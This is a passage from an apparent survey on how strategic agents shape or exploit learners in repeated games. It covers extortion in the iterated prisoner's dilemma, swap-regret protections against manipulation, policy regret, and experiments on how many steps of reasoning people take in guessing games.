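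Refusing lowers the player's payoff by 3/7 a round and the extortioner's by 9/7. If the extortioner then lowers χ to 1, both average −1, which is 4/7 a round better for the player than giving in, so three rounds at χ = 1 would make up for four rounds of refusal. The extortioner has less to gain from a standoff. It gets 1 less than a fair split in each round of refusal and only 2/7 more than a fair split in each round of successful extortion, so it needs three and a half rounds of extortion to make up for one round of refusal.

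All of this assumes that the extortioner is paying attention. Press and Dyson advise it to "go to lunch" and leave its rule running if the opponent merely adapts, but to stay and watch if the opponent has a theory of mind. The second piece of advice seems doubtful if the extortioner can make its absence known. An opponent that knows nobody is watching has no reason to refuse, so the better its theory of mind, the sooner it should give in. People may react similarly. In the experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortion did better than generosity when the games were long and the players knew they faced a computer.

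Understanding can be more useful when both players have it. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), a published exchange about the result, Press describes an enforceable "treaty" in which each player sets the other's average at −1 and, if its own average drops, lowers the other's for a while. This is possible because the same algebra lets a player fix its opponent's average anywhere between −2 and −1, though not its own. For instance, a player who cooperates with probabilities 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, in the order of the table, gives its opponent −1 whatever the opponent does.

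The treaty protects both players, but they have to know about it beforehand. Each player's score is fixed, so neither can improve its own score by defecting or cooperating. A learner that adjusts its strategy only to increase its own payoff would have no gradient to follow.

### Knowing the strategy is not enough

Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, use "theory of mind" differently, to mean that a player knows how its opponents behave and adjusts its play accordingly. As the first section showed, that knowledge only makes a player concede sooner to a fixed extortioner.

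They showed that when two players use memory-one strategies, which respond only to the previous round, each player's payoff is a ratio of two quadratic expressions. This narrows the search for a best response to a limited set of candidates. They then drew 1,000 random pairs of opponents and searched for the best memory-one strategy against each pair. Some of the winners were close to the zero-determinant family, but many weren't. Their average squared distance from the family was 0.34, compared with about 1.24 for a strategy that always cooperates.

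Glynatsi and Knight conclude that good play depends on adaptability more than on extortion. That seems right for a player facing a mixture of fixed opponents, but it has little bearing on shaping, because extortion works by changing what the opponent does and these opponents couldn't change.

Longer memory helped in the experiments. A strategy that also used the opponent's first two moves did at least as well as the best strategy that used only the last round for all 152 pairs tested, and often better. This doesn't contradict Press and Dyson's theorem that extra memory gives no advantage, because the theorem concerns a single opponent. With two possible opponents, the opening moves presumably help a player tell which one it is facing.

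In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024) developed a method for recognizing extortion without knowing the opponent's strategy in advance. They calculate how often a player cooperated after each of the four outcomes. Then, among the strategies that satisfy the extortion equation, they use the same distance measure to find the one closest to those frequencies, and read off its χ.

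With the payoffs used in the table, an extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, and its probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation equals the sum of its probabilities after the two mixed outcomes (0.8 = 0.3 + 0.5). A player who always defects also fits this pattern, but its estimated χ is −2, whereas an extortioner's must be above 1.

Short records can mislead. In a 20-round example, an extortioner that had a 50% chance of cooperating after its opponent defected did so only one time in five. A victim that has already given in is worse off, because it never defects and so never sees how the extortioner responds to defection, which is half of the evidence.

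Knight and colleagues also applied the method to a tournament of 204 strategies, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. An extortioner with a factor of 2 outscored its opponent in 85% of its matches but ranked 200th on points, averaging 1.82 a round. The top strategy averaged 2.94 and outscored its opponent in 23% of its matches. The highest scorers, which were produced by automated training, cooperated with one another and extorted some of the weaker strategies.

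The researchers take this as evidence that sophisticated strategies can recognize extortion and defend against it. If so, these strategies respond to patterns of play, without an explicit model of the opponent's beliefs or learning. But recognizing extortion doesn't give the victim better options against an extortioner that never changes. It helps only if the victim can make extortion unprofitable.

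### Strategies that don't bend

Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, instead fixed the victim's strategy and let the extortioner adapt. They call a strategy "unbending" if, against it, raising χ always lowers the extortioner's payoff and changing φ affects neither player's payoff. To maximize its payoff, an extortioner then has to lower χ toward 1, where the players split the gains equally.

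A forgiving version of tit-for-tat has this property. Suppose it always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates one time in five after a defection. Against it, an extortioner with χ = 3 gets an average payoff of −1.40, and the forgiving player gets −1.80. With χ = 2, their averages are −1.33 and −1.67. As χ approaches 1, both approach −1.

With these payoffs, the conditions in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023) require strategies of this type to have a forgiveness rate above zero and below one half. At zero, the strategy is tit-for-tat, which ends up in mutual defection with an extortioner, however small the extortioner's unfair demand. An extortioner that lowered χ slightly would earn no more than before, so it would have no sign that a fair split earns more. At one half, the extortioner loses exactly as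 much by cooperating as it gains in return.

Chen and Fu show that a zero-determinant strategy is unbending whenever its baseline, the payoff it would earn against a copy of itself, is above the mutual-defection payoff. They also describe a family of strategies, outside the zero-determinant ones, that always cooperate after mutual cooperation, always defect after defecting on a cooperator, and sometimes cooperate after the other two outcomes. How often they can cooperate after one of those two outcomes depends on how often they cooperate after the other. For example, a strategy that cooperates half the time after the other player defects on it can cooperate at most a quarter of the time after mutual defection.

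One member of this family is PSO Gambler, which an optimization algorithm tuned to score well in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, not to resist extortion. Win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one, is unbending only in harsher games, where the players' total payoff is lower when only one cooperates than when both defect.

An adaptive opponent might not keep using extortion, so Chen and Fu also let it adjust its responses to cooperation and defection separately. Against forgiving tit-for-tat, it always learned to respond to cooperation with cooperation. Against some members of the PSO Gambler family, it could instead settle near constant defection if it started there. With these payoffs, it would have earned more by cooperating, so this is again a failure of local learning.

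In these cases the extortioner is the learner and the unbending player is the shaper, although the unbending player has no model of anyone. Its advantage is that it doesn't adapt. This table compares it with two other victims, with the extortioner's average payoff first:

| Victim's strategy | Extortioner keeps χ = 3 | Extortioner adjusts χ to raise its payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −0.71, −1.57 | toward −0.50, −2.00 |
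| Forgive one defection in five | −1.40, −1.80 | toward −1.00, −1.00 |
| Always defect | −2.00, −2.00 | −2.00, −2.00 |

Being unbending lowers the victim's payoff by about 0.23 a round if the extortioner never changes, and raises it by up to 1 a round if the extortioner adapts. A victim that can't tell which kind it faces should therefore be unbending if it thinks the chance of an adaptive extortioner is above roughly one in five. But against a player who always defects, the forgiving strategy averages −2.2 a round, less than the victim could have guaranteed itself.

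Opponent modeling could help here, since a victim that knew how the extortioner learns would know when to hold out. But if the victim cooperates whenever it decides that holding out is useless, an adaptive extortioner can profit by appearing not to learn. This trick doesn't work on a victim that never considers whether holding out would work.

Unbending strategies work only on an extortioner that cares about its own payoff. An extortioner that wants to outscore its opponent has no reason to concede, because its gain is still χ times the victim's. Chen and Fu calculate that natural selection favors an extortioner with χ = 2 over PSO Gambler in a population of two. In any larger population, it favors PSO Gambler, whose copies cooperate with one another. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports that in a structured population the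 share of PSO Gamblers stays almost constant as extortioners raise χ.

*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) shows that extortion is unstable in large populations because two extortioners who meet earn no more than two defectors would. But removing extortioners from the simulations lowered average payoffs at every population size. Extortioners can spread by chance among defectors, and once they have, players do better by cooperating.

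### When both sides adapt

Chen and Fu also let both players adapt at once, each to raise its own payoff, and varied how fast each one learned. If the victim hardly adapts, the extortioner ends up playing fair. If the extortioner hardly adapts, the victim gives in, as in Press and Dyson's simulations. Between these extremes, the players are in an arms race, in which adapting fast brings immediate gains but can give the other player more influence in the long run. Press and Dyson likewise advise an extortioner to change its strategy slowly, since it takes many rounds to see how the opponent is responding.

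Chen and Fu report that even fast-learning victims could bring about a fair split if they stayed somewhat unbending. That condition is hard for an ordinary learner to meet, and Chen and Fu warn that players may stop resisting too soon because giving in brings a higher payoff in the short run. Chen and Zinger strengthen this warning by proving that, against an extortioner whose rule is fixed, a learner that starts out unbending and adapts to raise its own payoff will end up cooperating every round.

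## Theory of learning rules that limit a shaper without modeling it

Unbending players resist extortion partly because they don't adapt, but a learner that doesn't yet know how to play has to adapt. It needs a learning rule that a shaper can't exploit much. The best-understood rules of this kind don't model the shaper. The learner only reviews its own past choices and corrects a particular kind of mistake.

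### Getting taught and exploited

Opponent modeling can itself make an agent vulnerable to a shaper. In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) describe a player who notices a pattern in the opponent's moves and departs from equilibrium to exploit it. The opponent may have created the pattern deliberately and can now exploit the departure. Ganzfried and Sandholm call this the "get-taught-and-exploited" problem, a term from Sandholm's *Perspectives on multiagent learning* (2007).

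A small zero-sum game from Munoz de Cote and Jennings (2010), in *Planning Against Fictitious Players in Repeated Normal Form Games*, shows how bad it can get. The shaper picks a row, the learner picks a column, and the learner pays the shaper this amount:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | −1 | 2 |
| **Row 2** | 2 | −2 |

The learner remembers the shaper's last two moves and best responds to their frequencies. The shaper repeatedly plays row 1, row 1, row 2. After two row 1s, the learner expects another and picks column 1, but the shaper plays row 2 and wins 2. After one of each row, the learner prefers column 2, and the shaper wins 2 again by playing row 1. The shaper therefore wins 2 in every round, whereas equilibrium play by the learner would have held it to 2/7. Munoz de Cote and Jennings also show how to plan against a learner that remembers every past move, by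 timing when its best response switches from one action to the other.

Equilibrium play would avoid the trap but never exploit anyone. Leaving equilibrium to exploit an opponent can be unsafe even for a player that gambles only its winnings. Ganzfried and Sandholm point out that someone who is $50 ahead after 50 rounds of a fair game may just have been lucky against an equilibrium player, so risking the $50 can make their overall expected payoff negative. They first concluded that no player can exploit an opponent by leaving equilibrium and still guarantee the value of the game. Their later work found exceptions in games where some of an opponent's mistakes are gifts, because a player can risk what it gains from those gifts and keep the guarantee.

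Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, set three criteria for a learning algorithm. It should do nearly as well as possible against a chosen target class of opponents. Against a copy of itself, it should do about as well as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. Against any opponent, it should get nearly its security level. Their algorithm, Manipulator, starts by proposing a deal and punishing departures from it, and best responds if the opponent turns out to have a short memory. If its average payoff drops too low, it reverts to safe play. It did very well across a large set of games, especially against itself, but less well in the most adversarial games.

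The safety criterion is the weakest of the first section's tests of protection. It does not limit what a shaper outside the target class can gain, but the theory of regret provides such a limit.

### Regret and swap regret

Let a_t be the shaper's action in round t, b_t the learner's action, and u the learner's payoff. The learner's regret over T rounds is

regret = max over b of Σ_t [u(a_t, b) − u(a_t, b_t)].

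A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing its best single action throughout, against the moves the shaper actually made. In the zero-sum example, the learner would have averaged 0 a round by playing column 1 every time. It averaged −2, so its regret was 2 a round.

Swap regret allows a finer correction. Let f be a rule that replaces each action with some action, possibly the same one. Then

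swap regret = max over f of Σ_t [u(a_t, f(b_t)) − u(a_t, b_t)].

One choice of f, for instance, gives what the learner would have gained by playing Middle every time it played Right, with its other choices unchanged. Since f can also map every action to a single action, swap regret is never smaller than regret.

A learner has "no regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does. Several simple methods achieve this, including exponential weights, which plays each action with a probability that grows exponentially with what the action would have earned so far. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), a review of the field, shows that with k actions and payoffs between 0 and h, the average regret of exponential weights after n rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / n). The learner has to randomize, because an opponent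 that could predict its moves could make each of them a mistake. But it needs no information about the opponent's payoffs, beliefs or way of learning.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a no-regret learner in a zero-sum game limits its opponent's average payoff per round to the value of the game, plus an amount that shrinks to zero over time. The three-move rotation would therefore stop working against such a learner.

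### Misled by the totals

Other games can leave a no-regret learner open to manipulation. Deng and colleagues use this one, with the shaper's payoff first and e a small positive number:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, e | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The shaper wants to play Down while the learner plays Right, but if the shaper always plays Down, the learner's best response is Middle. Suppose the shaper commits to playing Up with probability p. If p is below one half, the learner's best response is Middle, and the shaper gets −2. If p is between one half and 1/(1 + e), the best response is Right, and the shaper gets 2 − 4p, which is at most 0. If p is higher, the learner plays Left and the shaper gets 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

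A shaper that changes its play partway through can do much better. For example, in a game of 1,000 rounds with e = 0.1, suppose the learner always plays whichever action would have earned the most so far. The shaper plays Up for 500 rounds, then Down for the other 500.

| Rounds | Shaper plays | Learner plays | Totals at the end (Left, Middle, Right) | Shaper earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
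| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

Middle is the best response to Down throughout the second half, but its cumulative payoff starts that half with a deficit of 500, which it doesn't make up until the last round. The shaper averages 0.9 per round, which approaches 1 as e shrinks.

The learner ends with a total of 0. No single action played in every round would have earned it more, so it has no regret. But its swap regret is large, because playing Middle in the 450 rounds where it played Right would have earned it another 450.

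Real no-regret methods shift gradually between actions, but Deng and colleagues prove that the trick works on all "mean-based" ones, which almost never play an action whose total is well below the highest. Examples include exponential weights and "follow the perturbed leader", which adds random noise to the totals and picks the highest. The shaper doesn't need to know which method it faces or watch how the learner responds, because the shaper's own moves determine the totals, and the totals are enough to predict a mean-based learner's next move.

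A learner that foresaw the switch would escape. Forgetting old rounds would also help, since it would erase the deficit Middle built up in them, but the learner in the zero-sum example remembered only two rounds and still lost every round. Keeping separate accounts is a better remedy.

### Separate accounts

Hartline describes a method by Blum and Mansour that turns any no-regret method into one with low swap regret. The learner runs one copy of the method for each action. The copy for Right learns only from the rounds in which the learner plays Right. In each round, every copy recommends probabilities for the actions, and the learner finds a mixture in which the probability of consulting each copy equals the probability of playing that copy's action. Each copy then receives the round's payoffs, scaled by the probability that the learner consulted it.

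In the worked game, the copy for Right has almost no data when the learner first turns to Right. The shaper is playing Down by then, and Middle earns 1 more than Right against Down, so the copy soon recommends Middle. The shaper then gets −2 for most of the second half, and its plan loses about 1 a round.

The protection holds in every game with finitely many actions, not just this one. To see why, take all the rounds in which the learner played some action b, and write down how often the shaper played each of its own actions in those rounds. If the learner has low swap regret, b must have been nearly a best response to that mixture, or replacing b would have gained it a lot. So the shaper earned little more in those rounds than it could have by committing to the mixture in advance and having the learner answer with b. No commitment of that kind is worth more than the Stackelberg value, V.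 Averaging over all the learner's actions gives

shaper's average payoff ≤ V + C · r,

where r is the learner's average swap regret and C is a constant that depends on the game. As r goes to zero, the shaper's advantage from manipulation goes with it.

This argument doesn't depend on how the shaper chose its moves, so the cap is the same whether it planned the whole sequence in advance or adapted to every move, and however deeply it modeled the learner.

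Ordinary low regret only ensures that the learner plays well against the shaper's overall mixture of actions. In the worked game, the shaper played Up half the time and Down half the time, and Right was a good answer to that mixture. But the learner played Right only when the shaper was playing Down.

A no-regret learner with only two actions automatically has low swap regret, so the manipulation can work only on a learner with at least three. With two actions, a replacement rule that changes anything must turn every action into the first, turn every action into the second, or exchange the two. The gain from the exchange is the sum of the gains from the other two rules, so if those are small, it is small as well.

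Low swap regret is also necessary for a guarantee that limits a shaper in every game. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a learning algorithm ever incurs swap regret R, there is a game in which a shaper can earn R/2 more than the Stackelberg value allows over the same number of rounds. The proof builds this game around the algorithm's mistake, so the result doesn't mean that a shaper can profit in every game. It also covers only algorithms that choose on the basis of their own past payoffs. An agent that also studied the shaper's payoffs might avoid trouble in the particular games where its swap regret is high. A learner without that information needs low swap regret to get the guarantee, however sophisticated it is in other ways.

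Deng and colleagues show that a shaper can always get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant. The shaper plays its best commitment in every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner strictly prefers the response the shaper wants. Low swap regret protects a learner from the extra harm a shaper could do by changing its strategy over time, but not from a shaper that commits to a fixed strategy.

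### Slow guarantees and hidden information

Hartline warns that the cap can take a very long time to bite. In this game, the Stackelberg value is again 0:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, e |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The shaper wants the learner to play Left, which the learner has only a slight reason to avoid. With e = 0.01 and a shaper that plays Up half the time, playing Left lowers the learner's payoff by 0.005 a round and gives the shaper 0.5. The constant C is 1/e, or 100 here, so even a tiny remaining regret allows the shaper a large gain. If the learner's method is tuned for payoffs between 0 and 1, the tighter of Hartline's general bounds guarantees that the shaper averages less than 0.1 only after about 5.5 million rounds. A learner may well do better than its worst-case bound, but such a guarantee is of very little use in a game as short as the 12-round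 ultimatum game.

In a Bayesian game, the learner has private information, called its type, such as how much a buyer values the item on sale. Running a separate low-swap-regret learner for each type is the natural extension, but it doesn't always limit the shaper to the Stackelberg value. Mansour and colleagues give simple games where the shaper still gains a fixed amount per round above that value.

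This extension breaks down at the step in the cap's proof that compares the shaper's moves in each group of rounds to a single commitment. When there are several types, a high-value buyer and a low-value buyer may bid low in different rounds. By varying its play over time, the shaper can then show each type a different mixture of moves, which no single commitment could do.

Mansour and colleagues' solution is "polytope swap regret", which is based on replacing whole plans, each specifying an action for every type. Keeping this regret low restores the cap. But three actions and ten types give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans, and the running time of their algorithm grows with the number of plans. They suspect that some slowdown of this sort is unavoidable.

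Hartline notes that low swap regret is also not enough in extensive-form games, where players move in sequence. This is expected because Bayesian games are a special case of extensive-form games, with hidden types set by an opening chance move. Many of the settings where shaping matters in practice, including auctions and bargaining, have hidden information, several moves or both. Hartline reports that in the pricing problem that started this line of work, a seller could extract a mean-based buyer's entire surplus.

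### What the learner gets from the cap

The cap limits the shaper's payoff but may hardly change the learner's. In the worked game, the learner averaged 0 while the shaper manipulated it. If the learner had low swap regret, the shaper's best payoff would be 0, and every way of getting it would leave the learner with between 0 and e. The protection therefore lowers the shaper's payoff by almost 1 a round and barely raises the learner's.

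It doesn't guarantee a fair share either. Powers and Shoham give an example of a game where teaching pays, again with the shaper's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is always better for the shaper in a single round, so the only equilibrium is Down and Left, which gives the shaper 2 and the learner 1. The shaper can teach the learner to play Right by sticking to Up, which raises their payoffs to 3 and 2. This works on a learner with low swap regret, so the cap doesn't block all beneficial shaping.

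But the shaper can do better still by playing Up just over a third of the time, since Right remains the learner's best response. The shaper then averages about 3.67 and the learner about 0.67, which is less than the learner would get at the equilibrium and no more than its security level. Because the learner has only two actions, the cap applies to every no-regret method here, and none of them prevents this outcome.

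In the prisoner's dilemma, a no-regret learner does badly in a different way, because it must defect in almost every round. Each cooperative move earns it 1 less than defecting would, so its regret equals the number of times it has cooperated. The theorem's Stackelberg value is −2 because it is for a single round, in which the learner defects whatever the shaper commits to. A shaper that commits to a rule for the whole repeated game can approach −0.5.

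In the long run, such a learner is as safe as the always-defecting agent in the first section, but it misses the same gains from cooperation. Powers and Shoham make this criticism with an example in which no-regret play earns a payoff of 1 against tit-for-tat and cooperation earns 3.

Naive learners in simulations end up cooperating with a shaper, but a no-regret learner doesn't, because the naive learner takes into account how its opponent's current policy reacts to its moves, whereas the regret formula treats the opponent's moves as fixed. Since the formula leaves out the opponent's reaction, a no-regret learner can't respond to threats or to promises such as "I'll cooperate if you do".

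Outsiders may prefer that learning agents not cooperate. Hartline also discusses pricing algorithms, which can learn something like tit-for-tat and keep prices high, so both sellers gain at their customers' expense. One regulatory proposal would require a seller to show that its algorithm has low swap regret, as a test of competitive behavior.

### Opponents that react

Policy regret puts the opponent's reactions back into the accounts. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, defines it as

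policy regret = max over π of Σ_t [V(π, R(π)) − V(π_t, g_t)].

Here π_t is the learner's policy in episode t, g_t is the opponent's response, and V is the learner's payoff for the episode. R(π) is how the opponent would have responded if the learner had used π all along. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects has no ordinary regret but has a policy regret of about 1 per round, because tit-for-tat would have cooperated if the player had cooperated from the start.

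No learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Powers and Shoham give the example of an opponent who either always cooperates or plays "grim", which means cooperating until the learner first defects and then defecting forever. The learner has to defect to find out which it faces. If the opponent plays grim, that defection permanently ends the opponent's cooperation. If the learner never defects, it misses the gains from defecting against an opponent who always cooperates.

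Researchers therefore assume that opponents have limited memory. Arora considers opponents that respond only to the learner's last few policies, and whose responses change smoothly with those policies. Neither player has to see the full state of the game. Arora's algorithm achieves policy regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, and no algorithm can improve on that rate in general.

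The algorithm keeps a set of candidate models of the environment and of how the opponent responds. It adopts the policy that looks best under the most favorable candidate, plays it for a stretch, and drops it early if the results contradict that model. To achieve low policy regret in this setting, a learner therefore has to predict how the opponent's play will change in response to its own, which the learners with low swap regret did not need to do. This puts it a step up the ladder of learning.

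Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use a more demanding benchmark called Repeated Policy Regret. It compares the learner to strategies that can react to the history of play and change over time. They prove that this regret can't be kept low unless the comparison strategies change slowly and all the players have imperfect memories. They require the influence of the past to fade exponentially, because if memory were only cut off after a few rounds, a player could still use its recent moves to encode what happened earlier.

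In Liu and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who minimize ordinary regret end up defecting and get 0.2 each. Two tit-for-tat players get 0.6 each and have low Repeated Policy Regret, though their ordinary regret is high. But low Repeated Policy Regret doesn't ensure cooperation, because two players who always defect also have it, since neither could do better against the other. In experiments on stag hunt, where two players do best by jointly choosing a risky action, Liu and colleagues found that minimizing their measures could lead to more cooperative outcomes.

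Counting the opponent's reactions when measuring regret also makes the learner vulnerable to extortion again. The best fixed policy against an extortioner is to cooperate every time, so a learner with low policy regret has to learn to give in. Low policy regret therefore makes a player respond to demands as well as offers, while low regret in the ordinary sense makes it ignore both. To fit the memory condition of Liu and colleagues, the extortioner would have to make an occasional random move, which changes little.

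### Choosing a learning rule in advance

If no kind of regret is best everywhere, we can still ask which learning rules to avoid. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) studies a learner that knows its own payoffs but not the shaper's. The learner commits to an algorithm, and the shaper then picks the sequence of moves that is best for itself. One algorithm dominates another if the learner does at least as well with it whatever the shaper's payoffs are, and clearly better for some of them. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it.

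One way to compare learning algorithms is by their menus. An algorithm's menu is the set of long-run outcomes that a shaper could bring about by playing against it, where an outcome is how often each pair of actions occurs. The shaper picks the outcome it likes best. All algorithms with low swap regret have the same menu, and every no-regret algorithm's menu contains it. A no-regret learner with high swap regret therefore lets the shaper bring about every outcome in that shared menu, plus others.

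Any algorithm with low swap regret is Pareto-optimal, but exponential weights and its relatives are not, at least in some large classes of games. There are infinitely many Pareto-optimal algorithms, and the rule that dominates exponential weights often does not have low swap regret. A learner can add outcomes to the basic menu and stay Pareto-optimal, roughly as long as each is better for the learner than the worst outcome already there.

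Some additions are worthwhile because a learner can gain from being easy to manipulate. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite research on contracts, in which one party pays another for results. In that research, both parties can do better when the paid party uses a manipulable no-regret method.

A change to the worked game shows how this can happen. The learner now receives an extra 1 whenever the shaper plays Down, and the shaper gets a tiny bonus for Up and Left. The learner's extra payment is the same for all three of its actions, so it doesn't affect what the learner plays. If the learner has low swap regret, the shaper's best plan is to play Up forever, which gives the shaper its tiny bonus and the learner e. If the learner is mean-based and has no regret, the shaper can play Up for half the game and then Down, as before. The shaper then gets about 1 a round and the learner about 0.5,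 so both do better than they would under the cap.

Whether to give up the cap depends on the shaper's payoffs. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) assumes the learner starts with a list of payoff functions the shaper might have and a probability for each. It shows how to efficiently compute the no-regret algorithm that is best for the learner on average. The algorithm has an outcome for each kind of shaper, and the learner plays its part in the one the shaper picks. If the shaper departs from that outcome, the learner switches to play with low swap regret. A learner that is wrong about the shaper's payoffs may gain less than it hoped, but it keeps the no-regret guarantee.

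Because that algorithm is no-regret, it still can't offer cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Without the no-regret requirement, an algorithm can make such offers, but the best one is much harder to find. The 2025 paper gives efficient methods when either the game or the list of possible shapers is small, and proves that a key step in its approach is computationally intractable in general.

The learner in this setup has taken over the shaper's role, because it commits first and the other player best responds to its algorithm. The learner needs to know what the other player wants, but not how deeply that player reasons, as long as that player can find its own best response.

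## Experiments on how deeply people reason in one-shot games

People often miss their best response because they misjudge what others will do. Economists have studied this with games that people play only once, or several times without learning the results. These experiments measure how many steps of reasoning people take, and show that the payoff from an extra step depends heavily on how many steps everyone else takes.

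### Two thirds of the average

In the best-known of these games, everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran it with 67 people in four groups, for a prize of 20 German marks (about $13). In other groups, the target was half the average or four thirds of it.

Level 0 players guess at random, so their guesses average 50. Level 1 players guess two thirds of that, about 33, level 2 players guess about 22, and so on. In the only equilibrium, everyone picks 0, because if everyone picked the same higher number, any player could win alone by guessing slightly lower.

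Suppose the average turns out to be 36, which is close to what Nagel's groups produced. The target is then 24:

| Player | Guess | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 50 on average | 26 |
| Level 1 | 33.3 | 9.3 |
| Level 2 | 22.2 | 1.8 |
| Level 3 | 14.8 | 9.2 |
| Level 4 | 9.9 | 14.1 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 24 |

In the guessing game, level-2 players come closest to the winning number. Level-3 players miss by about as much as level-1 players, and playing the equilibrium does almost as badly as guessing 50. As with Holmes and Moriarty, players do best when they reason exactly one step further than their opponents.

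Nagel counted guesses from 30 to 37 as level 1 and guesses from 20 to 25 as level 2. With targets of one half and two thirds, nearly half of the first guesses were close to one of these two levels, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or deeper. Nobody picked 0. In the two-thirds groups, about a quarter of the players were at level 2, which was also the level of the best guess.

The clusters moved when the target changed, so people weren't just picking favorite numbers. But different reasoning can lead to the same guess. Someone might notice that two thirds of the average can't exceed 67, rule out every guess above that, and treat the remaining numbers as equally likely. They would then expect an average of about 33 and guess 22, as a level-2 player would, without thinking about what level-1 players do.

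### Reading levels from choices

To separate such explanations, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, had 88 people play 16 different games, each with a new partner and no feedback. Each player had a target, such as 0.5 or 1.3, and earned more the closer their guess came to their partner's guess multiplied by that target. Each player's guesses also had a lower and an upper limit, which differed between players and games.

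In one game, the first player has limits of 100 and 900 and a target of 0.5, and the second has limits of 300 and 500 and a target of 0.7. A level-1 first player expects the middle of the partner's range, 400, and guesses 200. A level-1 second player expects 500 and guesses 350, so a level-2 first player guesses 175. A level-2 second player would guess 140 but can't go below 300, so a level-3 first player guesses 150. That is also the first player's equilibrium guess, so researchers can't use this game to distinguish level-3 from equilibrium reasoning.

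Other guessing games can distinguish between these types of reasoning. When the product of the two players' targets is slightly below 1, the equilibrium is near the players' lower limits, and when it is slightly above 1, the equilibrium is near their upper limits. Low-level players' guesses hardly change between the two cases. Each type of reasoning therefore produces a distinctive series of guesses over 16 games, and 43 of the 88 people matched one such series exactly in at least seven games. Of these 43, 20 were at level 1, 12 at level 2 and three at level 3, while eight played the equilibrium.

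Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game in which counting steps is almost the only natural way to think. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The obvious starting point is 20, so a level-1 player requests 19, a level-2 player 18 and a level-3 player 17.

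Of the 108 economics students, 74% chose 17, 18 or 19. Afterwards, the researchers asked them to explain their choices in writing. Nearly everyone who chose 18 or 19 described this kind of reasoning, as did 77% of those who chose 17. Only one student explained a choice as four steps of reasoning, and those who chose still lower numbers often said they had guessed.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, estimated depth across many experiments at once. They assumed that the share of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution,

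f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

where τ (tau) is the average number of steps. Estimates of τ averaged 1.61 over 24 sets of guessing-game data. For 60 estimates from other kinds of games, the median was 1.55, and half of them lay between 0.98 and 2.21. Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a general-purpose value.

The table shows the share of players that value implies at each level, alongside the results of the other two experiments. The Costa-Gomes and Crawford figures come from their strictest classification, which also takes into account what information people looked up before guessing.

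| | Camerer and colleagues, τ = 1.5 | Costa-Gomes and Crawford | Arad and Rubinstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 22% | not included | 6% |
| Level 1 | 33% | 33% | 12% |
| Level 2 | 25% | 16% | 30% |
| Level 3 | 13% | 1% | 32% |
| Level 4 or deeper | 7% | not included | 20%, mostly guesses |
| Equilibrium | not included | 11% | not included |
| Other or unclear | none | 39% | none |

In these experiments, few people reason beyond three steps, but estimates of how common each level is differ, partly because the methods differ. Camerer and colleagues' formula assigns everyone a level, while Costa-Gomes and Crawford left over a third of their players unclassified. Arad and Rubinstein's model with levels 0 to 3 fitted their data best when it treated about a third of the choices as random.

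These numbers also depend on what the researcher assumes about level 0. Schipper and Zhou prove that any choice that survives the repeated elimination of bad strategies counts as level 1 under some belief about level 0. In the guessing game, for example, someone with a hunch that the average will be 33 guesses 22 after one step of reasoning.

### What an extra step earns

Arad and Rubinstein's data make it possible to calculate the value of each step. Requesting 17, for instance, pays 17 for certain and another 20 if the other player requests 18, which 30% did, so it earns 23 on average. Against the students who took part, each request would have earned:

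| Request | Level | Average payoff in shekels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 16.2 |

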